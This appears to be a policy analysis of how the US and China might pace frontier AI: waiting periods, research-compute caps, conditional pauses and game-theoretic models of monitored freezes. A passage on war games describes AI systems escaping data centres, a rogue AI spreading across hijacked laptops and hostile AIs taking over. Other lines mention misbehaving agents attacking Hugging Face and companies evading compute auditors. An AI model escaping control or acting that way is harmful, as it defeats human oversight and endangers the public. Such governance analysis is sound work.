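Amodei's most specific proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still test and sell the model in the meantime.

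The rule targets recursive self-improvement, and it has more effect the faster models improve. If a new generation arrives once a year, a 75-day wait leaves researchers with slightly outdated tools for part of the year. If one arrives every three months, researchers are nearly a generation behind all the time. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to hold research back only slightly, and the AI Futures Project thinks this could make them more willing to accept it.

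Lifland used the project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for 60–90 days also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of the delay by making many small upgrades. In August the AI Futures Project suggested a longer wait of about nine months.

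To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a new model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exemptions for safety research and testing would make that harder. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could also run the new model on machines the auditors were not watching. Auditors would therefore need a full account of how the company uses its compute, even if the rule never mentions compute.

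Under a waiting period, a company would often sell a model before it could use the model for its own research. The AI Futures Project welcomes this, because the public would see new capabilities earlier. But it could also help China in the race, because a Chinese laboratory with access to the model could distil it or use it for research while the American company was still waiting. A rule that also barred customers from using the model for AI research would remove their legal advantage over the developer, but Chinese laboratories that use fake accounts would probably ignore it.

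### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute limits the share of a company's chips that it may use to make AI more capable. The company can use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year. The AI Futures Project's stricter August proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

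Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If a company normally uses half its compute for capability research, an 80/20 split between customers and research would slow that research by 37%. Capping research at 15% of compute would slow it by 45%, and capping it at 5% would slow it by 68%.

The 80/20 split should slow progress more as AI does more of the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a fixed number of human researchers, the split slows progress by 34%. If AI systems do all the work on the same capped chips, the split reduces labour as well as compute, and progress slows by 60%. Tadepalli also disputes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research.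 After allowing for the company's growing research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If that is right, limiting compute would be more effective than METR's figure suggests.

Companies would log every job on their chips, with its owner, purpose and running time, and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. They might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Anthropic already publishes compute allocation as one of three measures of its progress, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

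Separating safety research from capability research is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful work as capability research, since missing real capability work is worse than restricting some harmless work. A company could also get around the restrictions by moving research to another firm's computers, or by training its next model on answers that the current one writes for customers.

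On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method could not verify a real slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using 15% of its compute might be using 21%. By the square-root rule, it would then be advancing 18% faster than it claimed.

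The AI Futures Project would also deal with doubtful safety research by making companies publish the code and results. A company gains little from capability research if it has to give the results to its competitors. But those competitors include Chinese laboratories, so any capability research done under the safety quota would speed up diffusion. The project recognises this danger and would let auditors approve some secrecy.

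In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on research compute to be about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more lasting effects on how companies work.

### Why a six-week training delay buys two or three days

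Anthropic decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low.

The delay is so short because Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods and data, and use the results when the run begins. The model arrives late but is better than the one they would have trained in December. They mainly lose the help that the new model would have given them in the meantime. If it would have made their research 5–7% faster, going without it for six weeks would set them back two to three days. Halting all capability research would set them back nearly the full six weeks.

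A waiting period does more than a one-time training delay because it applies again each time a better model arrives. A company can also partly make up for a training delay by starting the run with more chips. Anthropic says it wants to use the delay to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

### How a domestic rule can raise the global risk

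The AI Futures Project also described a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would make companies stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. How fast a company could advance would depend on its evidence of safety, so nobody can say in advance how much delay the rule would cause. Checking compliance would depend on the assessors' judgment. In August the project considered the ceiling the best system in principle. By December, Lifland was arguing for caps on research compute and against Amodei's preference for blocking models that lack adequate safety measures.

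Gan compared such rules in the model of a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower doesn't exist, all the rules make the leader safer. The ceiling lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that research must use older models, much like a waiting period, lowers it to 68%. With a follower that keeps racing, the results are quite different:

| Rule for the leader | Chance of a catastrophe anywhere | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
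|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months |
| Older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 9.9 months |

The ceiling and the older-models rule do badly because they slow the leader mainly near the end. At full speed, the leader covers the second half of Gan's capability scale in about three months out of 18, but that half contains three-quarters of the risk. Both rules lengthen that stretch. This gives the follower time to get close with highly capable systems of its own, and Gan assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast. The leader causes fewer catastrophes, but the follower causes so many more that the total rises. A fixed limit on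 research compute spreads the delay over the whole period, so more of it comes while both countries' systems are still fairly weak.

In August the AI Futures Project argued for slowing down late, when the risk is highest and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. That is sensible for a country with no rival close behind. Gan's result suggests that a leader whose rival is racing to catch up should do more of its slowing down early, or get the rival to slow down too.

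However, the increase in global risk depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both countries. A slower leader gets there later, so the danger lasts longer. Without the assumption, the two rules barely change the chance of a catastrophe, which is 99% with no rule, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with older models. Limiting research compute still lowers it the most, to 86%.

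The last row of the table shows that a leader can do more safety research without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies this choice for a single laboratory. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. Customers get worse service, but the leader keeps its lead. This doesn't ease the pressure on the follower, because the leader advances as fast as before.

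### What each instrument costs in lead

A delay takes the same amount of time off the leader's calendar lag if the follower keeps its old pace. With a lag of six months, the modelled delays would cost at most:

| Instrument | Delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 1–2% |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–4 weeks | 8–15% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2–5 months | 33–83% |
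| 15% cap on research compute | about a year | all of it |

The real losses should be smaller, because a follower that copies the leader also slows down when the leader does. How much smaller depends on the follower's own research. In Gan's analysis, the follower is so weak that a leader using 5% of its compute for capability research stays comfortably ahead. But on Parrack's compute figures, a leading American laboratory needs to use about 14% to avoid falling behind its Chinese counterpart. Under a 5% cap it would then lose its lead, and under a 15% cap it would keep almost none of it in the long run.

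Parrack suggests that American laboratories keep a safer margin by using about twice as much compute for research as Chinese ones. For the leading laboratory, that would mean a cap of about 29%. By the square-root rule, it would advance about a quarter more slowly than it does with half its compute on research, and still do research about 1.4 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart at equal capability. These figures assume that Chinese laboratories use half their compute for research. If they used more, the Americans would have to raise the cap to keep that margin.

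Parrack also doubts that going at full speed saves as much time as it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of those setbacks. The time saved could make up for the few days lost to a training delay, and perhaps for a 14-day wait, but is unlikely to make up for a year's delay.

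The leader would also benefit from the compute it took away from research. Parrack argues that with nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good. That would be a real economic and military advantage, but it would help much less against a significantly more capable Chinese system.

### Whether China would notice

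China can see when American companies release models, but not which models their researchers use or how they divide their chips. A waiting period is especially hard to see from outside. Companies might release products as often as before, and each product would reach the public sooner relative to its use inside the company. A Chinese analyst might therefore think that a company following the rule had sped up.

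An example with invented numbers shows how much verification matters. Suppose China thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States sincerely wants mutual limits. It expects 50% of sincere leaders to cap research compute, but only 10% of leaders that seek dominance. If China can verify the cap, its estimate rises to 77%. If it can't, and another 40% of dominance-seeking leaders would announce a cap and evade it, then both kinds of leader are equally likely to announce one. China's estimate would stay at 40%, and the United States would have limited its research without gaining any trust.

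The six-week training delay has the opposite weakness. Anthropic announced it publicly, but gave up so little that a company bent on winning could easily have done the same. If 80% of sincere leaders and 70% of dominance-seeking ones would delay like this, China's estimate of the probability that the leader is sincere rises only from 40% to 43%.

Amodei's other proposals also affect how China reads a slowdown. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his response to people who worry about China. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including three bills he supports. Mowshowitz agrees with him. This is a good answer for Congress, but it would strengthen China's suspicion that the United States is trying to contain it.

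Kokotajlo still expects that regulating at home first will help the talks. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a law and policy site, that he regretted having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China in *AI 2040*, his group's scenario. Domestic rules would at least give American negotiators a tested system to propose, and they could be easier to pass because many Americans want them whatever China does. If China saw that the gap had stopped growing, the rules could also reassure it even if it didn't trust American motives.

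A compute cap is the best candidate for this, because it produces regular figures and takes a visible share of chips away from research. But China would have little reason to trust auditors chosen by American companies or officials. The AI Futures Project accepts that an international version would need more access and probably monitoring equipment in the data centres, such as devices that record network traffic. A rival that could check the figures would also learn how much of its own compute it would have to devote to research to catch up.

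## Pauses that depend on what the rival does

A leader that slows down alone has no hold over the follower. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to give it one by tying the leader's restraint to the follower's behaviour. They differ in who has to act first and in how the restraint ends:

| Design | What starts it | What the rival must do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause first, then negotiate | The leader's own decision | Negotiate seriously and accept a joint slowdown | A deal, or the leader's judgment that the rival will race regardless |
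| Regulate at home, then invite | Domestic rules | Adopt similar rules | No set end |
| Stop together | An agreement that both sides can check | Stop at the same time | Presumably a breach by either side |
| Tighten in stages | Success with earlier, weaker steps | Match each step | Solving the safety problems, or withdrawal after notice |
| Stop at a stated danger | Models that come too close to causing global harm | Accept the same test | Evaluators' judgment that it is safe to go on |

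### Who stops first

Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause before China had promised anything, and would resume slowly only if the talks failed. The US government would have to decide when the talks had failed, and China would be catching up in the meantime. If the United States did resume, Lifland would also look for ways to slow China down.

Kokotajlo would start with domestic rules, then offer China concessions to match them. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined telling China that the rules were already helping it by slowing American companies, and proposing to work out matching Chinese rules within four weeks. Starting at home would reduce the danger immediately. If governments negotiated first, a company might make a breakthrough before they finished. He admits that China would catch up a little, and it would benefit from a slower United States whether or not it matched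 the rules.

Amodei would stop only if China did too. Leath (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, that Amodei told ABC News a pause would have to be verifiable and agreed to by all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries. Amodei added, "I don't trust China at all." In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

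He repeated the condition on 6 December, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The News International quotes him as particularly doubtful that a global pause would last. He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China through security measures and export controls, while China limited its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party. Both countries would then slow down, but neither in return for the other's restraint.

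Less than a week earlier, Amodei had argued against any pause. A pause that included China would answer his objection that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first, but not his worry about losing AI's benefits.

Hughes's offer of 1921 was also conditional, but it came with a list of ships to scrap. Amodei's condition needs a similarly specific proposal, and waiting for China will not produce one. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could make a pause harder to verify, because the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in its country are. It could want a deal but be unable to prove that it had stopped. He therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its chip controls properly or repeal them.

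### Limits that tighten in stages

Countries could build up verification by starting with steps that need little of it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a six-stage path of this kind, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt.

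In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments would start tracking chips. In the second, the two countries would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential systems every year and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are being used.

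The limits would take effect only in the fourth stage. They include a ban on training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. The last two stages cover researching how to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

Under this order, the leader doesn't have to stop until it can check on the follower. But nothing limits capabilities during the first three stages, so the leader keeps advancing and the follower still has reasons to be suspicious. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. If the remaining steps take years, companies may build the systems that the fourth stage is supposed to prevent.

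### Stopping when a danger appears

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a treaty that would restrict development only when models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe, and governments could enforce the network's decisions by controlling computing power. The article's main argument is that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. People who expect it in two years and people who expect it in ten could sign the same treaty, because it would not restrict development until the danger was near.

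The exact wording of the trigger could decide who benefits. In the introduction's example, the leader is at 120 points, the follower is at 90 and both gain 5 a month. If they agree that no country may go beyond 130, the leader gets there in two months and stops, while the follower may keep going and draws level six months later. If the treaty instead requires both countries to stop as soon as either reaches 130, the follower stops at 100 and the gap stays at 30 points.

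China would prefer a limit that applied to each country separately, while the United States would prefer one that stopped both at once. They would also have to agree on how to test whether the limit had been reached. DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed by several months about how far behind a single model was, even though no treaty obligation depended on the answer.

### How long a leader can afford to pause first

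A leader that pauses before its rival needs to know when it must restart. Suppose the follower needs 12 months to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates. The leader refuses to let the remaining catch-up time fall below three months, and it needs two months to get its research back to full speed. The follower keeps advancing during those two months, so the leader has to subtract them as well:

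longest pause = catch-up time − reserve − restart time = 12 − 3 − 2 = 7 months

The answer depends heavily on the first number. The next table shows what happens if the leader plans for 12 months and is wrong:

| True catch-up time | Longest pause it can afford | Position after a seven-month pause and a two-month restart |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | Three months of catch-up time left |
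| 9 months | 4 months | Level with the follower |
| 8 months | 3 months | Behind for the past month |
| 6 months | 1 month | Behind for the past three months |

When the catch-up time falls by a third, from 12 months to eight, the longest allowable pause falls by more than half. The compute figures suggest a catch-up time of seven to nine months, which would allow a pause of two to four months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up if the US paused, which would allow a pause of about one month.

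A leader could watch the follower's progress and end its pause early if the follower was catching up too fast. But companies often use models internally before releasing them, and evaluators then need time to test them, so the leader may learn of the follower's progress late. If its information is two months old, the leader has to shorten its pause by another two months. That leaves a pause of five months if the catch-up time is 12 months, and one month if it is eight.

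Seven months would have been enough for the Washington conference, which took twelve weeks, but not for the nuclear talks with Iran, which reached a final agreement almost 20 months after the interim deal of November 2013. In 2026 the United States and China took about four months to hold an AI dialogue after agreeing to have one. A pause of two to four months would therefore help mainly if negotiators had already settled most of an agreement.

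Pausing first also limits how slowly the leader can go afterwards. If a leader starts with 12 months of catch-up time, pauses until three are left, and then resumes at half the follower's speed, it stays ahead for another six months. If it had gone at that pace from the start, it would have stayed ahead for two years. Lifland's plan to pause and then resume slowly uses the same lead for both, so a longer pause means a faster pace later.

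### When a moratorium serves both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a common objection to a moratorium, that each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, holds only if governments are not worried enough about losing control of superintelligence.

In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing is faster, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, which is equally bad for both countries. They base the 15% on their reading of surveys of AI researchers. A country gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if anyone loses control. W is the advantage of coming first, from 0 to 1. C measures how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be.

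If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A country that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ.

One of the paper's cases sets W at 1, so that second place is worth nothing, and σ at 0.1. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 73% of the time if both countries make the same choice. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds by about 4.5. If losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good, so that C is 3, the payoffs are:

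| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Leader 0.73, follower 0.27 | Leader 0.10, follower 0.25 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 0.37, follower −0.34 | Leader 0.17, follower −0.22 |

If one side pauses, the other does better by pausing too, slightly better if it is the follower and much better if it is the leader. But each would race if it expected the other to race, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

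The model gives a condition for when a country should pause if its rival does. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the country should pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

In this example, C has to be at least 0.4 for the leader and 2.8 for the follower. The follower has to be more frightened because it would probably come second after a joint pause, so it has less to lose from a gamble. A country should pause even against a racing rival if

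C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1

which works out at 4.3 for the leader and 13.4 for the follower. If both countries put C below 2.8, they race. Between 2.8 and 4.3 they can end up with either a joint pause or a race. Above 4.3 the leader pauses whatever happens, and the follower then does best to pause as well.

These formulas count against the idea that a bigger American lead would make China keener on a deal. If the lead doubles to 0.2, the level C must exceed for the follower to join a pause rises from 2.8 to 3.6, while the level for the leader to pause alone falls from 4.3 to 1.4. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

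Making second place less bad works better. If second place is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the follower in the original example joins a pause once C reaches 1.7. A leader could try this by promising to share the benefits of AI, but the follower would have to believe the leader would keep the promise after winning.

The model may make a moratorium look better than it would be in reality. When both countries pause, one of them still wins, safely and with the same odds as before, so the "pause" is closer to developing superintelligence with the greatest care than to a long halt. Each country also chooses only once, so the model cannot show what happens when one pauses, watches the other and reconsiders.

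### If the two governments judge the danger differently

Roussel and colleagues assume that C is the same for both countries and leave differing beliefs to later work. Their formulas still show how differing beliefs could prevent a joint pause. If the lead stays at 0.1 and American leaders put C at 5 while Chinese leaders put it at 1, the United States pauses regardless of what China does. China expects a payoff of 0.44 from racing against a paused rival and 0.27 from joining the pause, so it races. If American leaders put C at 3 instead, they race too, because they expect China to race.

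A moratorium therefore depends more on the follower's fear than on the leader's. The paper argues that concern is rising, but it relies mostly on Western evidence, such as open letters, polls of Americans and the British and American safety institutes. One exception is the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which China also signed. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal if they come to understand the risk or realise that they will not catch up. He thinks the United States is more likely to hold out, because a country in the lead finds it easy to believe that things are going well.

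Even if both governments put C at 3, they need very different amounts of trust. By the payoffs in the table, the leader should pause if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will pause too, while the follower needs to be at least 86% sure that the leader will pause. This is a good argument for the leader to pause first, provided the follower can see that it has stopped. But the follower gains very little by joining the pause, with a payoff of 0.27 against 0.25 for racing. If Chinese leaders put C at 2.5, they would race even if the United States paused, and American leaders have no way of measuring what Chinese leaders believe.

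### Whether China would believe a threat to resume

In Lifland's plan, China has a reason to negotiate because the United States will otherwise end its pause. But the United States would be threatening to resume work that it had stopped because it thought the work was extremely dangerous.

The range is narrow in the model. In the example with a lead of 0.1, a leader that puts C above 4.3 prefers to stay paused even if the follower races, so its threat to resume is not credible, whereas a leader that puts C at 3 would resume. Campaigners who convinced Washington that AI was likely to cause human extinction would make a pause easier to get but the threat to end it harder to believe.

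Beijing has some reason to doubt such a threat. Eisenhower declared the United States free to test nuclear weapons from the start of 1960, but it waited more than 20 months, until the Soviet Union had tested first. A law could make resumption the default by ending the pause automatically unless Congress renewed it. Lifland's version also might not frighten China very much, because he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

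The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a different threat. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it still tries to build superintelligence, other countries may sabotage or even bomb the facilities. Nobody has to restart dangerous research to carry out this threat. But the two countries that matter most have nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb their data centres may be no easier to believe.

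### What an end date does

A leader can make its threat clearer by announcing when the pause will end. The date gives a deadline to a follower that wants a deal, but a follower that doesn't want one can wait until it passes. The follower in the earlier example values winning at 100 and an agreement that leaves it second at 40, so it signs if its chance of winning is 30%. If waiting out a seven-month pause would raise that chance to 45%, it does better to attend the talks and agree to nothing.

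Leaving out the date does not solve this, because the follower could then prolong the pause by attending more meetings. A better arrangement would be a short pause that the leader renews only in return for a concession it can check. The leader might stop for one month and extend the pause only if China stopped a training run or admitted inspectors to a data centre. A follower that conceded nothing would gain at most three months, one from the pause and two from the restart, instead of nine. The leader would also lose less if it had overestimated the catch-up time.

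Short renewals also have drawbacks. China may not be able to open a data centre to foreigners within a month even if it wants to, and anything it can do that quickly may prove little. Companies would also keep their next training runs ready in case the pause was not renewed.

### Triggers that come too late

A power that waits for a clear danger before stopping may recognize it only when it is too late. In the best-known attempt to play this out, the AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. Most games start a few months before AI research is fully automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns.

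Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that American and Chinese players often agree to a drastic shutdown of their data centres, though not in most games. They usually agree only after something like an AI escaping from a data centre, and by then it is usually too late. About four games ended with nearly all the world's data centres shut down under an international agreement, while a rogue AI moved between hijacked laptops and one or both governments ran a small secret project on smuggled chips. The group ran out of time before finding out who would have won.

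Players also ignored earlier warnings. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned as many people as they could that they could not safely build their successors, and recommended a pause. The players running the companies ordered the systems to go faster because the companies had to beat their competitors.

These games are weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are. The group that runs them already expected a dangerous race, and it used some of the games as research for *AI 2027*, its best-known scenario. The person who plays the AI decides whether it is hostile. The games also start only a few months before full automation, so the players have little time to agree on anything. The games are better evidence that people who refuse to consider a shutdown can change their minds within a turn or two.

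Real governments can also reverse their positions. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Kokotajlo also cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of Anthropic's Claude because users might bypass its safeguards. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, neither the leading AI power nor its rival stopped AI development.

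Agreeing on a trigger in advance could let governments decide sooner, because they would not have to start negotiating in the middle of an emergency. But a trigger early enough to be useful will probably be a test result, before any visible harm has occurred. Leaders would have to halt a profitable industry because of a test score, and the players in these games mostly acted only after something had gone badly wrong.

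The project has also run about ten games that begin with both governments wanting something like Plan A, its proposal for a verified joint slowdown. These went much better on average. In about two of them, however, a new administration removed the limits after a couple of years, and hostile AI systems took over during the race that followed. In at least one of those, the governments had restricted computing power so bluntly that safety researchers had made little progress by the time the limits ended.

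## How long a mutual freeze stays safe as compute grows

If both countries freeze AI development while they negotiate, the leader's advantage no longer shrinks as the talks continue. But the freeze becomes harder to keep over time because companies go on installing chips. The later a country broke the freeze, the more chips it would have and the less time it would need to reach the frozen frontier.

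In the introduction's example, the leader stops at 120 points and the follower at 90. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and gains 5 points a month, it catches up in six months. If it starts a year later, when extra chips let it work twice as fast, it catches up in only three months, although the gap is still 30 points.

The computing power used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of US GDP. A freeze would probably reduce that spending, but customers would still want more chips to run existing models.

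In Gan's model, where compute keeps doubling every six months, a follower that cheats at the start of the freeze needs 12 months to catch up. If it complies for a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, 5.7. The time falls more slowly than in the simple example because this follower relies heavily on copying, which extra chips do not speed up. Even so, inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would be in time if it began at the start of the freeze, but more than a month too late if it began a year later.

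A long freeze is attractive because it leaves more time for safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 27%, barely below the 29% for a leader that pauses alone. But a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months is overtaken, while two countries pausing together can continue, lowering the chance to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures again assume that the first country to reach the top of the capability scale ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the chance of a catastrophe is still 79% after a 24-month mutual pause.

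### The agreement game

Gan uses a game played at a single review date to work out how long two rivals would keep such a freeze. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses it. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to comply or secretly advance. If only one country cheats and inspectors discover it in time, the other can restart its own programme.

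The payoffs before monitoring costs are:

| | Follower complies | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader complies** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country's payoff combines the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the risk of a catastrophe, which is 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both complied.

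Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, it ends up in a race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32%. If inspectors would detect a breakout *m* times a month on average and the response window is *w* months, the chance of detection within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032, or one detection every 31 months on average.

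Both governments must also be willing to bear the burden of monitoring, which lowers each one's payoff by 27*m*. Complying is therefore worth 2.5 − 27*m*, which beats racing only if *m* is no more than about 0.056.

Gan's Proposition 4 combines the two requirements. If *C* is the payoff from mutual compliance, *T* from undetected cheating and *R* from racing, and η is the cost of each unit of monitoring, then cooperation can last only if

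ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w ≤ (C − R)/η

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter a breakout, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for. If the countries differ, there must be enough monitoring to deter the more tempted one, but no more than the less willing one will pay for. With the payoffs above, the condition holds if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

In the main example, the follower's catch-up time sets the window:

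| Months into the freeze | Catch-up time after a breakout | Monitoring needed | Payoff from complying, after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months by month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but doing so would leave both countries worse off than racing, which has a payoff of 1.0.

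Even when the condition is met, the freeze can fail, because both governments do better by cheating if each expects the other to cheat. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout has a 68% chance of success, so the monitoring protects the leader only if the risk of failure deters the follower from trying. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the freeze, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for.

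### What moves the date

Gan reran the example with different inputs:

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
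| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| The follower expects only 45% of the control after a race | 8.9 months | 10.8 |

Shared safety research makes compliance safer, and therefore more valuable. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for inspections.

Cheaper monitoring lets the countries afford more of it, which makes up for the shorter time a cheating country would need to catch up. At half the cost, they can keep cooperating almost to the end of the planned 36 months. By month 31.8, catching up would take all of the remaining 4.2 months, so a cheating country could no longer get ahead before the leader restarted on schedule. At double the cost, the freeze would be unsafe even on the first day, because catching up would need to take 13.8 months and would take only 12.

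A follower that expects to come second gets less from the agreement, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay.

These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government values survival or control of AI, and nobody knows what monitoring would cost. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk that inspectors learn secrets.

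The assumption about copying matters just as much. Parrack's compute figures gave a catch-up time of roughly seven to nine months, assuming copying supplies a quarter to a half of the follower's progress. In Gan's two closest cases, cooperation lasts until month 2.5 if the follower initially needs 7.6 months to catch up, and until month 8 if it needs 9.1. At the bottom of the seven-to-nine-month range, a freeze could barely begin. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last into the second year in the first case and until slightly after the end of that year in the other. A freeze between the United States and China may therefore depend on cheap monitoring from the start.

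The game also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. That makes sense if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because the follower could use it for a cyberattack. But in Gan's main scenario, the leader would restart and still reach the top of the capability scale first. If only reaching the top first mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating.

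A more dangerous race can also weaken the agreement, because it makes the leader's threat to restart harder to believe, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The game's 40% risk from a race is lower than the 80% in Gan's own scenario. At 80%, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safer, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

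### Stopping the growth of compute, or making it reversible

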